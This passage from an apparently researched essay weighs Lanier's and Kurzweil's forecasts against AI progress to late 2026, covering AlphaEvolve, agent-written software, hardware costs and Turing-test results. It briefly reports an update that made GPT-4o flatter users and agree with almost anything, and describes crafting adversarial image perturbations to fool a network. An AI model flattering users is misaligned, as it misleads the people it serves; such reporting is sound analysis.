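The acceleration may also have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had struggled to train larger models for two years and then applied two years of delayed research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described the model that came out around March 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the bend in the scores might have come from how OpenAI measured them. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubted this, but noted that OpenAI had used only a small sample of code and had changed how it divides text into tokens since GPT-4.

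With less than a year of data after the bend, nobody can yet tell whether it marks a lasting acceleration or the clearing of a backlog. Either way, the history is much less regular than Kurzweil's curves for hardware. Pretraining barely improved while reinforcement learning improved quickly, and then pretraining jumped. Gundlach and colleagues had also found that a couple of large inventions mattered more than a steady stream of small ones.

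### Could evolution write useful code?

Lanier wouldn't count on evolution to write code. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which writes useful code by a kind of evolution.

A person gives AlphaEvolve a working program and a second program that scores it, for example by measuring how fast it runs. A language model reads some of the best versions so far and suggests changes. AlphaEvolve runs each new version, scores it, and keeps the good ones as parents for the next round.

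Google reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to assign jobs to the computers in its data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. AlphaEvolve also made one of the main calculations in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best for this kind of matrix was 49 (7 × 7), achieved by applying a method from 1969 twice, and nobody had improved on it in fifty-six years.

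These results contradict Lanier's forecast but support some of his reasons for it. Earlier researchers usually changed programs at random or swapped pieces between them, and nearly every random change to a program breaks it. AlphaEvolve still uses Darwinian selection, but its changes come from a language model trained on an enormous amount of human code, so many are changes a competent programmer might try. Lanier had suggested that human thought adds something to blind evolution, and here the training data supplied a good deal of human thought.

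He also said that evolution was brilliant at optimising and stupid at strategising. AlphaEvolve's best-known results are all optimisations, in which a person had already chosen the problem and there was a number to improve. John Holland's objection at Stanford in 2000, that an evolving program needs a fitness test, also still applies. A computer can easily count multiplications, but nobody has written a program that reliably scores how pleasant a word processor is to use.

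Sakana AI, a company, and researchers at the University of British Columbia applied the same approach to AI agents with the Darwin Gödel Machine, also introduced in May 2025. It is a coding agent that edits its own program and keeps the versions that perform well. Its success rate on a standard set of programming tasks rose from 20% to 50%. The agent changed only the ordinary code around its language model, such as its tools for editing files. The model's weights, which change more slowly than that code, stayed the same.

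### Rewriting the layers underneath

Lanier's other specific claim was that a layer of software that can change fast can't change very much, so that no program running on Linux would become clever enough to rewrite its own operating system. AlphaEvolve had already contributed a small change to hardware, which is below the operating system and is about the slowest layer to change. It suggested removing some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google's engineers included the change in the design of a future AI chip.

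In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported a larger test in which AI agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor. Almost all other software, including the Linux kernel, depends on a compiler. Carlini ran sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 at the same time, without internet access. They produced 100,000 lines of code in almost 2,000 sessions, which cost about $20,000 in fees. The compiler could build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of the cases in a demanding set of tests.

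The compiler wasn't a complete replacement for existing ones. It relied on GCC for a small piece of code needed to start Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisation turned off. The agents could also compare their results with GCC's, and people had spent decades writing down what a C compiler should do. The project shows that AI can rebuild a slow layer of software, but not that it can invent a better one, which is closer to what Lanier's colleagues had in mind.

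Carlini also found that, towards the end, new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. The agents were writing ordinary code, and this is a common problem as such code grows. Lanier had suspected that non-human programmers might not escape it, and in this case he was right.

The company Cursor had similar trouble a month earlier. It announced that a large group of agents had written more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week, but outside programmers who downloaded the code couldn't get it to compile at first.

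AI agents now help write a lot of code. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), in September 2026 people and agents saved 7.38 billion sets of changes on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, more than five times as many as a year earlier. But researchers reported in METR's *Notes* for March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. Maintainers may reject working code because it is hard to read or doesn't fit the rest of the project, and both faults make the next change harder.

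Large AI models still mostly run on Linux, much as Lanier's colleagues imagined. They became capable because their weights changed, and they didn't need to rewrite Linux to become intelligent. Lanier was right that the slow-changing layers of software tend to last, but he was wrong to think that they determined how much the layers above could do.

### How trained models break

Neural networks cope much better than written rules with an unfamiliar accent or a spelling mistake, but they can still fail suddenly. In a well-known 2014 experiment, researchers at Google started with a photograph that a network identified as a panda with 58% confidence. They changed every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, and the network then identified the picture as a gibbon with 99% confidence. They calculated the change with the same method that training uses to adjust a network's weights,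 but they adjusted the picture instead, in the direction that made the answer worse. Ordinary damage to a photograph rarely has such an effect, but an attacker can search for a change that does.

Language models are also unevenly reliable. The same model may solve a problem that would take an expert a day and then make a mistake that a child would notice. A programmer can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines and change them, but a trained model has no such lines to correct. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users and agree with almost anything. Each change to the training had looked reasonable separately. The company restored the previous version within days. Developers can also train a model further to remove a fault, but this adjusts many weights at once and may affect unrelated behaviour.

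Producing all of this learned software still requires conventional software and hardware. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, it used 16,384 processors that had to exchange results at every step, so one failure could stop them all. Over 54 days, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Most of the failures were in the hardware, but software bugs caused 54 of them. A system this large kept breaking, as Lanier would have expected, but the training succeeded because Meta's engineers had planned for failures. They regularly saved copies of the weights and wrote programs that restarted the job, and they had to do substantial work by hand only three times.

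A fault can be harder to deal with when the program keeps running. In August and September 2025, three separate faults in the software that ran Anthropic's models made Claude's answers worse for some users. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Another, in a compiler for Google's AI chips, sometimes made the program leave out the most probable next token. The model's weights were undamaged and Claude still produced fluent text, so engineers took weeks to separate the three faults from one another and from the normal variation in its answers. A conventional program with such a serious fault would probably have crashed, and engineers would have found the fault sooner.

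## Did hardware and machine intelligence arrive when Kurzweil said?

Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy hardware equivalent to a human brain by 2020, and that software to match would exist by around 2030. The hardware date has passed, and as of December 2026 AI has advanced far enough for a provisional judgement of the software prediction.

### What $1,000 bought in 2020

Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, the same figure he had used in his 1999 book. The RTX 3080, a graphics card that Nvidia released in September 2020, is a good test of his forecast. AI researchers commonly use graphics cards, which do thousands of calculations at once and so provide a lot of computing for their price.

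The card cost $699, according to Neowin's *Nvidia introduces GeForce RTX 30 series headlined by the $1,499 RTX 3090*, and CG Channel's *Nvidia unveils GeForce RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090 GPUs* (2020) gave its speed as 29.8 trillion calculations a second. At that price, $1,000 bought about 43 trillion calculations a second. Kurzweil's figure for the brain is about 470 times that.

This speed is for 32-bit numbers. Neural networks work nearly as well with less precise numbers, and the card has special circuits that multiply 16-bit numbers much faster. *NVIDIA Announces the GeForce RTX 30 Series* gives their speed as 119 trillion calculations a second, which reduces the shortfall to a factor of about 120. Nvidia advertised 238 trillion, but that figure counts calculations the card can skip when half of a network's weights are zero. Kurzweil meant 1999 dollars, and $1,000 in 1999 was worth about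 $1,550 in 2020, so adjusting for inflation reduces the shortfall to a factor of about 75.

### How fast is a brain?

The result depends even more on the estimate of the brain's speed, which is extremely uncertain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than thirty experts and compared several ways of estimating how much computation would be enough to do everything a brain can do.

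Carlsmith's preferred method counts signals between neurons. A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ connections, and he thought an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. He allowed between 1 and 100 calculations for each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations a second.

Kurzweil's figure assumed 200 calculations a second at each of 10¹⁴ connections. If each connection instead carries one signal a second, and each signal takes one calculation, his total falls to 10¹⁴ calculations a second. In 2020, a single RTX 3080 could do that many 16-bit calculations a second and cost about $700, which was within the $1,000 Kurzweil had allowed.

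Another method estimates the brain's computation by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Hans Moravec had assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, which takes about 10⁹ calculations a second. Scaling that up gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. But the retina also does other things, such as anticipating motion, and the neural networks that best predict its signals use far more computation. Scaling up from those networks gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

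Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ calculations a second was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. He avoided calling any of these figures "equivalent" to a brain. He compared the problem to working out how many bricks would make a bridge when the only bridge nearby is steel. A builder might find a number that is enough, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is equal to.

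The table compares $1,000 of hardware with both men's figures. It includes the RTX 5080, a newer Nvidia card, which does about 56 trillion 32-bit calculations a second, 225 trillion at 16 bits and 900 trillion at 4 bits. The row for AI chips uses an average from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends.

| $1,000 worth of | Bits per number | Trillion calculations a second | Shortfall on Kurzweil's figure | Shortfall on Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ |
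|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080, September 2020 | 32 | 43 | 470 times | 23 times |
| RTX 3080, September 2020 | 16 | 170 | 120 times | 6 times |
| AI chips, end of 2025 | 16 | 88 | 230 times | 11 times |
| RTX 5080, October 2026 | 32 | 28 | 710 times | 36 times |
| RTX 5080, October 2026 | 16 | 113 | 180 times | 9 times |
| RTX 5080, October 2026 | 4 | 450 | 44 times | 2 times |

By his own estimate of the brain, Kurzweil's hardware forecast clearly failed, and hardware still falls short of it in 2026. In an interview, Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil*, he uses the lower figure of 10¹⁶, but this only halves the gap. He can claim success if the true requirement is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range, but only because he overestimated the computing power of both the brain and future hardware, and the two errors cancelled out.

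### Why the hardware was late

The table also shows that $1,000 bought fewer calculations in October 2026 than in 2020, at the same precision. *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (Stockton, 2026) reported that the card's price had doubled from the original $999. *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (TechSpot, 2026), which tracks the cheapest cards in stock in ten countries, found that prices had risen 35% in three months. By late November, the top card in the range cost $6,500, according to *The Best GPUs of 2026* (TechSpot, 2026).

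The comparison with 2020 is slightly unfair, because the RTX 3080 quickly sold out and resellers charged far more than $699. The price rises may also be temporary. If the RTX 5080 went back to $999, $1,000 would buy twice as much computing as the table shows, still far below Kurzweil's figure.

The longer trend matters more. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* analysed 470 graphics cards released between 2006 and 2021. The table compares its results, and Epoch AI's later results for AI chips, with the rates Lanier and Kurzweil assumed.

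| Price-performance of | Doubling time | Growth over 20 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Processors, according to Kurzweil | 1 year | 1 million times |
| Computers, according to Lanier | 1.5 years | 10,000 times |
| AI chips bought from 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 years | 3,500 times |
| Graphics cards used in AI research, 2006–2021 | 2.07 years | 810 times |
| All graphics cards, 2006–2021 | 2.46 years | 280 times |
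| Best-value graphics card each month, 2006–2021 | 2.95 years | 110 times |

Kurzweil's one-year doubling time assumed that transistors would keep getting faster as well as smaller, but clock speeds mostly stopped rising in the mid-2000s. Without that half of the gain, his reasoning gives a doubling time of two years, which is close to what Epoch AI measured.

The faster improvement in AI chips has been uneven. Epoch AI found that price-performance barely improved from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation of chips. The plausible range for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years. These figures also use maximum speeds from specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach. Lower-precision arithmetic has contributed to the gains as well. Epoch AI found that chips' 16-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years, and that number formats designed for AI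 brought further gains.

Kurzweil used to defend his forecasts by arguing that, because computing power grows exponentially, underestimating the brain by a factor of a billion would delay the result by only about a quarter of a century. If computing power doubles every 2.46 years, the older rate for graphics cards, the delay would be about 74 years. In 2020, the computing power that $1,000 could buy fell short of his forecast by a factor of 120 at 16-bit precision. Closing that gap takes nearly seven doublings, which would put brain-level computing for $1,000 in about 2032 at the recent rate for AI chips, or about 2037 at the older rate.

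### Lanier's million-fold computer

Lanier's guess of a cheap computer a million times faster than his own falls due around 2030.

A fast home computer in late 2000 cost roughly $2,000 and had a one-gigahertz processor that could do about 2 billion 32-bit calculations a second. In October 2026, an RTX 5080 graphics card also cost roughly $2,000. It does about 28,000 times as many calculations a second at 32 bits, 110,000 times as many at 16 bits and 450,000 times as many at 4 bits. Lanier's doubling time of eighteen months gives a factor of 165,000 over twenty-six years, which is between the 16-bit and 4-bit results. Kurzweil's doubling time of one year gives a factor of 67 million, which is far above all three.

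Lanier made the better hardware forecast, although he offered it casually and was probably just repeating the usual version of Moore's law. Whether the full millionfold gain arrives by 2030 depends on the numerical precision used. Reaching it takes little more than one further doubling at 4 bits, but five at 32 bits. The gain also applies only to work that can be split into thousands of parallel pieces. A program that must run one step at a time is perhaps a few dozen times faster than it was in 2000.

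### Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil forecast that software would enable a machine to pass the Turing test by around 2030, according to Fourmilab's review of his 2005 book. The publisher's note in his *The Singularity is Nearer* gives 2029 as his date for human-level intelligence.

In the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If judges can't do this reliably, Turing thought, we have as much reason to say that the machine thinks as to say that people do. He expected that by about 2000 a machine would do well enough that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes.

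In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Each staked $10,000, and the winnings go to a charity of the winner's choice. Kapor argued that people understand the world through their bodies and emotions, so judges would eventually detect a machine that had only read about human life.

The bet is still open, and its rules are much stricter than Turing's five minutes of questioning. Three judges each interview one machine and three people, for two hours apiece. The machine has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

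Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a test closer to Turing's. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), they recruited 284 people, some of whom were students and the rest paid participants on a research website. In each of about a thousand rounds, a judge spent five minutes chatting with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. If judges could not tell the two apart, they would pick the program in half the rounds.

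| Program | Share of rounds in which judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without a character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a character | 21% |

GPT-4.5 played a shy young person who knew a lot about internet culture and used slang. Judges chose it as the human significantly more often than they chose the real people. Jones and Bergen therefore showed a machine passing a reasonable version of Turing's test four years before Kurzweil's deadline.

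It is much weaker evidence about the bet. If each of Kapor's judges independently had a 73% chance of being fooled, the machine would fool at least two of the three with probability

3 × 0.73² × 0.27 + 0.73³ ≈ 82%.

But the bet gives judges two hours, not the five minutes allowed in Jones and Bergen's test, where judges mostly made small talk. An expert could use the extra time to ask questions that expose a machine, and might well recognise one because it knew more than a person would. GPT-4.5 is an old model by now, though, and its successors may do better. Nobody has published a result under the bet's full rules.

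### Whether the judge or the machine has changed

Lanier had objected to the Turing test itself. If a judge can't tell a person from a machine, he wrote, the machine may have become smarter, or the person may have become "less intelligent, less human-like". He thought Americans were already making themselves stupid to make software look smart, by borrowing money they didn't need because credit-rating programs rewarded it.

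The effect of the character on GPT-4.5's score partly supports him. Instructions to play the character doubled the model's success without adding to its abilities, because judges took slang and short answers as signs of a person. Since a machine can pass the test by seeming less knowledgeable, the test measures the judges' expectations as well as the machine.

Lanier wrongly predicted that a program would certainly win the large cash prize in an annual Turing test, the Loebner Prize, "sometime in the coming years". Kurzweil, who had served on its prize committee, dismissed the contest as a "narrow" test. The contest stopped after 2019 without anyone having won the main prize, shortly before language models became good enough to have a chance.

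### What AI could do by late 2026

Lanier's objection is much weaker when somebody checks the work itself. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The 240 projects include architectural drawings, animations, video games and data analysis, and half took the freelancer more than about eleven hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least as good.

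In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two other leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each succeeded on about 21%.

AI has gone further in mathematics. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson (2026) described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem concerns two ways of turning a grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, they are

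determinant = *ad* − *bc*, permanent = *ad* + *bc*.

The determinant and the permanent look almost the same, but the determinant is easy to calculate for large grids. The number of steps grows roughly as the cube of the grid's width. For the permanent, every known method takes a number of steps that grows exponentially. The AI-written proofs show that for any method using only additions and multiplications, the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the width. A computer can check both proofs line by line. The better-known question of P versus NP, which VP ≠ VNP resembles, remains open.

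These results are directly relevant to Lanier's forecast that computers would not become "semi-autonomous, superintelligent, virtuoso engineers" if software developed over the next half-century as it had over the last.

The forecast runs to about 2050, but part of it has already failed. AI agents work semi-autonomously, and a system that solves a problem specialists couldn't solve in more than forty years is superhuman at some kinds of mathematics. Calling AI agents "virtuoso engineers" is still too generous, because the best one fails on nearly six in ten of the freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues examined the early failures and found damaged files, unfinished work, and drawings of the same building that didn't match.

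Lanier can also point out that he only predicted what would happen if software kept developing as it had, and most of AI's progress came from training on data instead of from conventional programming. But this defence makes his forecast much less interesting, because he was arguing with people who expected software to change.

### Kurzweil's marks for 2009 and 2019

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* listed many forecasts for 2009 and 2019, so we can check whether Kurzweil's dates are generally reliable. He graded the 2009 forecasts himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Of 147 forecasts, he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, which put 86% in the top two grades.

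Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organised an independent assessment, *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the same chapter into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated just over 40% as true or weakly true. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 forecasts for 2019, and the volunteers rated about a quarter as true or weakly true and more than half as plainly false.

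| Forecasts for | Marked by | Number | Mostly or entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% |
| 2009 | Volunteers | 172 | a little over 40% |
| 2019 | Volunteers | 105 | about 25% |

Much of the difference between the two marks for 2009 comes from how strictly each marker read the forecasts. Kurzweil counted a forecast as essentially correct if the technology arrived a year or two late. When he had forecast that people would commonly use a technology, he also tended to count it as correct if the technology merely existed. He forecast that in 2009 people would commonly use telephones that translated a conversation as they spoke. Phones could do this fairly well about ten years later. A strict marker would call the forecast false, but Kurzweil had foreseen something that many people in 1999 would have thought fanciful.

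These percentages don't account for how difficult the forecasts were. A list of safe forecasts would score well without being informative, so 40% on a bold list may be respectable. The decline from 2009 to 2019 is more informative, because both lists came from the same book and the same methods. Kurzweil expected, for instance, that driving would be automated on nearly all roads by 2019. His forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they reached, as we would expect if he had overestimated the pace of change.

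### The right date by another route

His date for machine intelligence is later than any of these forecasts, but it looks better than most of them. In 2016, researchers surveyed 352 machine-learning experts, whose combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2061. Kurzweil's "around 2030" now looks much closer to correct, though machines haven't reached that level yet.

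How much credit Kurzweil deserves depends on why his date was close. He derived it from two trends, cheaper hardware and better models of the brain. The hardware is more than a decade late by his own measure, and neuroscientists are nowhere near modelling every region of the brain. Since neither trend progressed as he expected, the accuracy of his date is no reason to trust the same method for later predictions.

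Kurzweil's hardware argument does better if we drop the $1,000 price limit. At 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a brain performs about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in thirty years. The leading models of 2023 took roughly that many to train, and in 2026 Anthropic was training most of its models with fewer than 10²⁶. So machines began to show broad abilities around the time companies could afford a training run that used as much computation as Kurzweil thought a person used in growing up. This may be a coincidence, since the result could vary by a factor of ten thousand across Carlsmith's range for the brain. But it fits Kurzweil's general idea that intelligence would become possible once there was enough computation for learning.

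Kurzweil's $1,000 machine could not have produced machine intelligence by itself. Carlsmith pointed out that hardware that can run an AI system isn't enough, because the system must first be trained. A computer as fast as Kurzweil's estimate of the human brain would take about 160 years to do 10²⁶ training calculations. Companies got the software sooner by using thousands of chips at once.

Kurzweil therefore deserves credit for the date, for expecting machines to learn rather than follow written rules, and for insisting that brittle software needn't prevent this. He deserves much less for the method that was supposed to make his dates dependable, which matters for the date that nobody can check yet. In *The Singularity*, he expected the total computing power of machines to overtake that of ten billion human brains around 2030. Based on Epoch AI's figures, all the AI chips sold in the last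 quarter of 2025 could together do about 5 × 10²¹ 16-bit calculations a second. By his estimate of the brain's computing power, that equals about 260,000 human brains.

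## How did the two men's views change afterwards?

Lanier spent several years looking for a fix for brittle software, and the one he proposed relied on pattern recognition, Kurzweil's field. Kurzweil kept his predicted dates and most of his arguments about software, but his case gradually came to depend less on copying the brain.

### Lanier looks for a cure

In December 2001, five months after Kurzweil's reply, Lanier made his complaint more precise in *The Central Metaphor of Everything*. He argued that Moore's law holds for things with simple interfaces to their surroundings, but not for things with complicated ones. A memory chip with a thousand times the capacity still only has to store and return numbers, whereas a simulated operation has to behave like a patient. Lanier said it took eighteen years and 5,000 patients to get the first surgical simulation ready to test. This version fits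 the evidence better than the manifesto did, because it allows some software, such as a matrix multiplication library, to keep up with the hardware.

Lanier (2003) proposed a remedy for brittleness in *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me to Believe in the Reality of Cats and Apples*. He traced the problem to the telegraph wire, which he thought had shaped how the founders of computer science imagined communication. A wire carries one signal at a time, so sender and receiver have to agree in advance on a protocol, which defines what each signal means. The parts of a program also communicate by protocols, and a small departure from one can stop the whole program.

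Lanier wanted the parts to recognise one another instead, much as a camera program recognises a face. Each part would present many values at once, and its neighbours would interpret the pattern. He called this "phenotropic" software, from Greek roots he translated as the interaction of surfaces. Pattern recognition, he wrote, "assumes the constant minor presence of errors and doesn't mind them". He admitted that the idea was speculative and untested on a large program.

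Kurzweil had already recommended pattern recognition in 2001 as an answer to brittleness, but for building intelligent machines. Lanier wanted to use it in ordinary software too.

### A slightly wrong name

Lewis (2018), in *Phenotropic Programming*, gave an everyday example. He searched a library catalogue for "lanier jared", and it asked whether he meant "lanier jaron". (Lewis's own introduction calls him "Jared Lanier", and readers can still tell who he means.)

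Suppose that one program sends this misspelt name to another, and let *d* be the number of letters that differ from an entry in the catalogue. The two kinds of program follow different rules:

- exact protocol: accept the entry only if *d* = 0;
- approximate matching: accept the nearest entry if *d* is at most 2.

"Jared" differs from "Jaron" by two letters, so the exact program finds nothing and the approximate one finds the right author. But "Jared" also differs from "James" by two letters. If the catalogue also lists a James Lanier, the approximate program may select him and continue without reporting an error. The library catalogue avoided this by prompting Lewis, but programs that exchange thousands of messages a second can't keep prompting a person.

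Small errors also add up. If each connection between parts works correctly 99.9% of the time, and nothing corrects the mistakes, a task that passes through 1,000 connections succeeds with probability

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

Lanier expected feedback to solve this problem. Each part would predict what its neighbours were about to do and adjust when it was wrong. His example was a program that tracked a person's face to animate a virtual head. The program could compare the head with the camera's picture and learn from the differences. This works because the camera supplies the right answer, but many parts of an ordinary program have nothing similar to check against.

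Lanier's other main example was a simulated heart connected to a simulated lung. The lung would infer from the movement of fluid that the heart had beaten, instead of receiving a message saying so. Lewis pointed out that the lung only needs to know the pressure, which Lanier already allowed it to measure, so it isn't clear what the lung would have to recognise.

Lanier's proposal to fill computers with programs that guess is also a little odd, because he so disliked Microsoft Word's guesses about what he meant to type.

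### Are genes more forgiving than programs?

In 2006 Lanier opened a debate in the online magazine *Cato Unbound* with *The Gory Antigora*, in which he now claimed that software was the only kind of information people had ever known that breaks before it bends. He argued that evolution can improve living things gradually because a small change in DNA usually has little or no effect, whereas a small change in a program too often causes a crash from which nobody learns anything.

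Eric Raymond, a programmer and advocate of open-source software, called this a "factual howler". In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier*, he cited the homeobox genes of fruit flies, which help determine where body parts grow. A mutation in one of these genes can give a fly legs where its antennae should be. Raymond added that people see few genetic failures because most victims die in the womb. Readers of the website Slashdot had made a similar objection three years earlier.

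Raymond was right that single mutations can be drastic, but Lanier had said only that they seldom are. Cells read the DNA of a gene three letters at a time, and 61 of the 64 possible triplets stand for an amino acid. Of the 549 ways to change one letter in these triplets, 134 leave the amino acid the same, 392 replace it with another, and only 23 cut the protein short. Each child is born with about sixty mutations that neither parent had, mostly outside genes. If one in twenty were fatal, only about 5% of embryos would survive (0.95⁶⁰), so deaths in the womb can't be hiding a high rate of lethal mutations.

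Lanier's claim about software is weaker. Typing random characters into a program nearly always ruins it, but larger random changes can be harmless. Eric Schulte and colleagues reported in 2013 that when they copied, deleted or swapped pieces of code at random in 22 programs, more than 30% of the changes left the program passing all its tests. The tests may have missed some damage, but the difference between genes and programs still seems to be one of degree.

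Raymond also said Lanier was blaming software in general for the faults of Windows, since Linux and Macintosh users had much less trouble. If Raymond was right, brittleness is a hard engineering problem rather than something inherent in software.

Lanier's essay included a deliberately farcical future in which a Cambodian living on a dollar a day in 2025 pays a quarter for a robot to cut out a cancer, while the owners of the big computer networks become almost a separate species. He wrote that brittle software would slow any such takeoff, but that if somebody got rid of brittleness, the scenario would become possible or even normal. In the manifesto he had allowed only vaguely for unforeseen advances, but in this essay he named the end of brittleness as the one that would matter.

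### How close was his cure to what worked?

Few people took up phenotropic software directly. Lewis found some research on networks of household devices in which an energy-management system could identify an oven by its pattern of electricity use, without the oven sending a message. Other researchers designed a programming system in which pieces of code spread information to nearby pieces, but they still had to label the information in advance.

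Trained neural networks resemble the proposal more closely. One layer of a network passes a long list of numbers to the next, and no programmer decides what each number means. Small errors in the numbers usually do little harm.

Lanier expected programmers to write small parts by traditional methods and connect them using pattern recognition. Modern AI systems are usually built the other way round, with training producing the part that recognises patterns and conventional code connecting it to everything else. In November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software.

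In his 2007 magazine column *Jaron's World*, Lanier described Embrace, an experiment he had begun in 1984 with Andy Hertzfeld, who wrote much of the original Macintosh operating system. Each window on the screen had a hidden character that could operate other windows as a person would. To add two numbers, it would use the same on-screen calculator as a person. Lanier hoped that web pages would one day use each other this way, because programs that recognised what was on the screen could adapt when details changed.

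Since 2024, several companies have released AI agents that do much the same thing. They work from pictures of the screen, move the pointer and type, and can often find a button after a designer has moved it. Lanier's idea needed a much better pattern recogniser than anyone had in 1984. He deserves credit for seeing what one would be good for, but he didn't foresee that people would eventually make it by training on enormous amounts of data.

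### "There Is No A.I."

Lanier kept objecting to the way people talked about AI. In *The Myth Of AI* (2014), he criticised a wealthy and influential technical subculture for treating computers as people and for believing that machines would inevitably overtake humanity.

Lanier had once expected rigid software to prevent AI, but he later praised AI for making software less rigid. In "There Is No A.I.", an essay *The New Yorker* published in April 2023, almost five months after ChatGPT's release, he wrote that many of the uses of AI he liked "rest on advantages we gain when computers get less rigid". He described the misery of watching someone at a doctor's front desk struggle to do what the software required, and thought AI might end it. He also gave the example of a website that could redesign itself for a colour-blind visitor.

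Lanier still denied that AI was a new kind of mind. He called AI "an innovative form of social collaboration", because a model combines things that huge numbers of people have written, drawn and photographed. He wanted companies to trace each result to the people whose work had contributed most, and perhaps to pay them, an idea he called "data dignity".

Lanier is right that models get most of their abilities from human work, but this doesn't settle whether they have minds, since people also learn most of what they know from others. It also doesn't limit what models can do. The AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Scott Aaronson described in November 2026 drew on generations of human mathematics, but no human had found a proof. Lanier's claim in 2000 was about what software could do, so later events could show it was wrong. Better models can't refute his newer claim, which is mostly about how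 to describe AI and who should benefit from it.

Lanier's worries changed too. In 2000 he joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from the robots. In the 2023 essay, he warned that people could design or operate the new technology badly enough to cause their own extinction. A *Guardian* interview from November 2022, listed on his website, has "Extinction is on the table" in its headline.

The same list includes several research papers on building virtual worlds with language models. Lanier had doubted that software could ever write better software, but he co-wrote a paper on LLMR, a system that uses a language model to program virtual reality. A user describes a scene or an object, one copy of the model writes the code for it, and another checks the code for mistakes. Lanier and his co-authors reported that the full system made about a quarter as many errors as GPT-4 alone.

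Lanier's position had settled by 2026. That January, the host of the podcast *Beauty at Work* introduced him as arguing that people had begun to worship their own creations. Foresight Institute's *Jaron Lanier on The AI future where humans get paid to be creative*, a summary of an interview from May, says he treats AI as a collaboration of human data and proposes an economy in which people earn money by contributing to it.

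### Kurzweil restates his case

Kurzweil answered the software objection again in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which he later said he had written partly to answer critics who thought software was "stuck in the mud" (*Kurzweil Responds*, 2011). Its pages on "The Criticism from Software" mostly repeat his 2001 reply to Lanier, including the landing software, the speech-recognition prices and the six-year doubling time for programmers. He also repeated, almost word for word, his "specific game plan" for getting the software of intelligence from the brain, and added more about improvements in algorithms.

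In *So what is the singularity*, a set of questions and answers about the book, Kurzweil wrote that if all intelligent software stopped working, "modern civilization would grind to a halt". This is a good answer to anyone who thought AI had achieved nothing, but each of these programs did one kind of job, and Lanier and Kurzweil disagreed about whether anyone could make a general one.

### Paul Allen's objection

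Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who later founded an institute for brain research, renewed the objection in October 2011. He and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *Technology Review* that running existing software faster wouldn't be enough. They called AI programs brittle, as Lanier had, because the programs couldn't apply their knowledge outside a narrow subject. The best medical programs contained an enormous amount of knowledge about the body, they wrote, but couldn't infer that a tightrope walker must have good balance.

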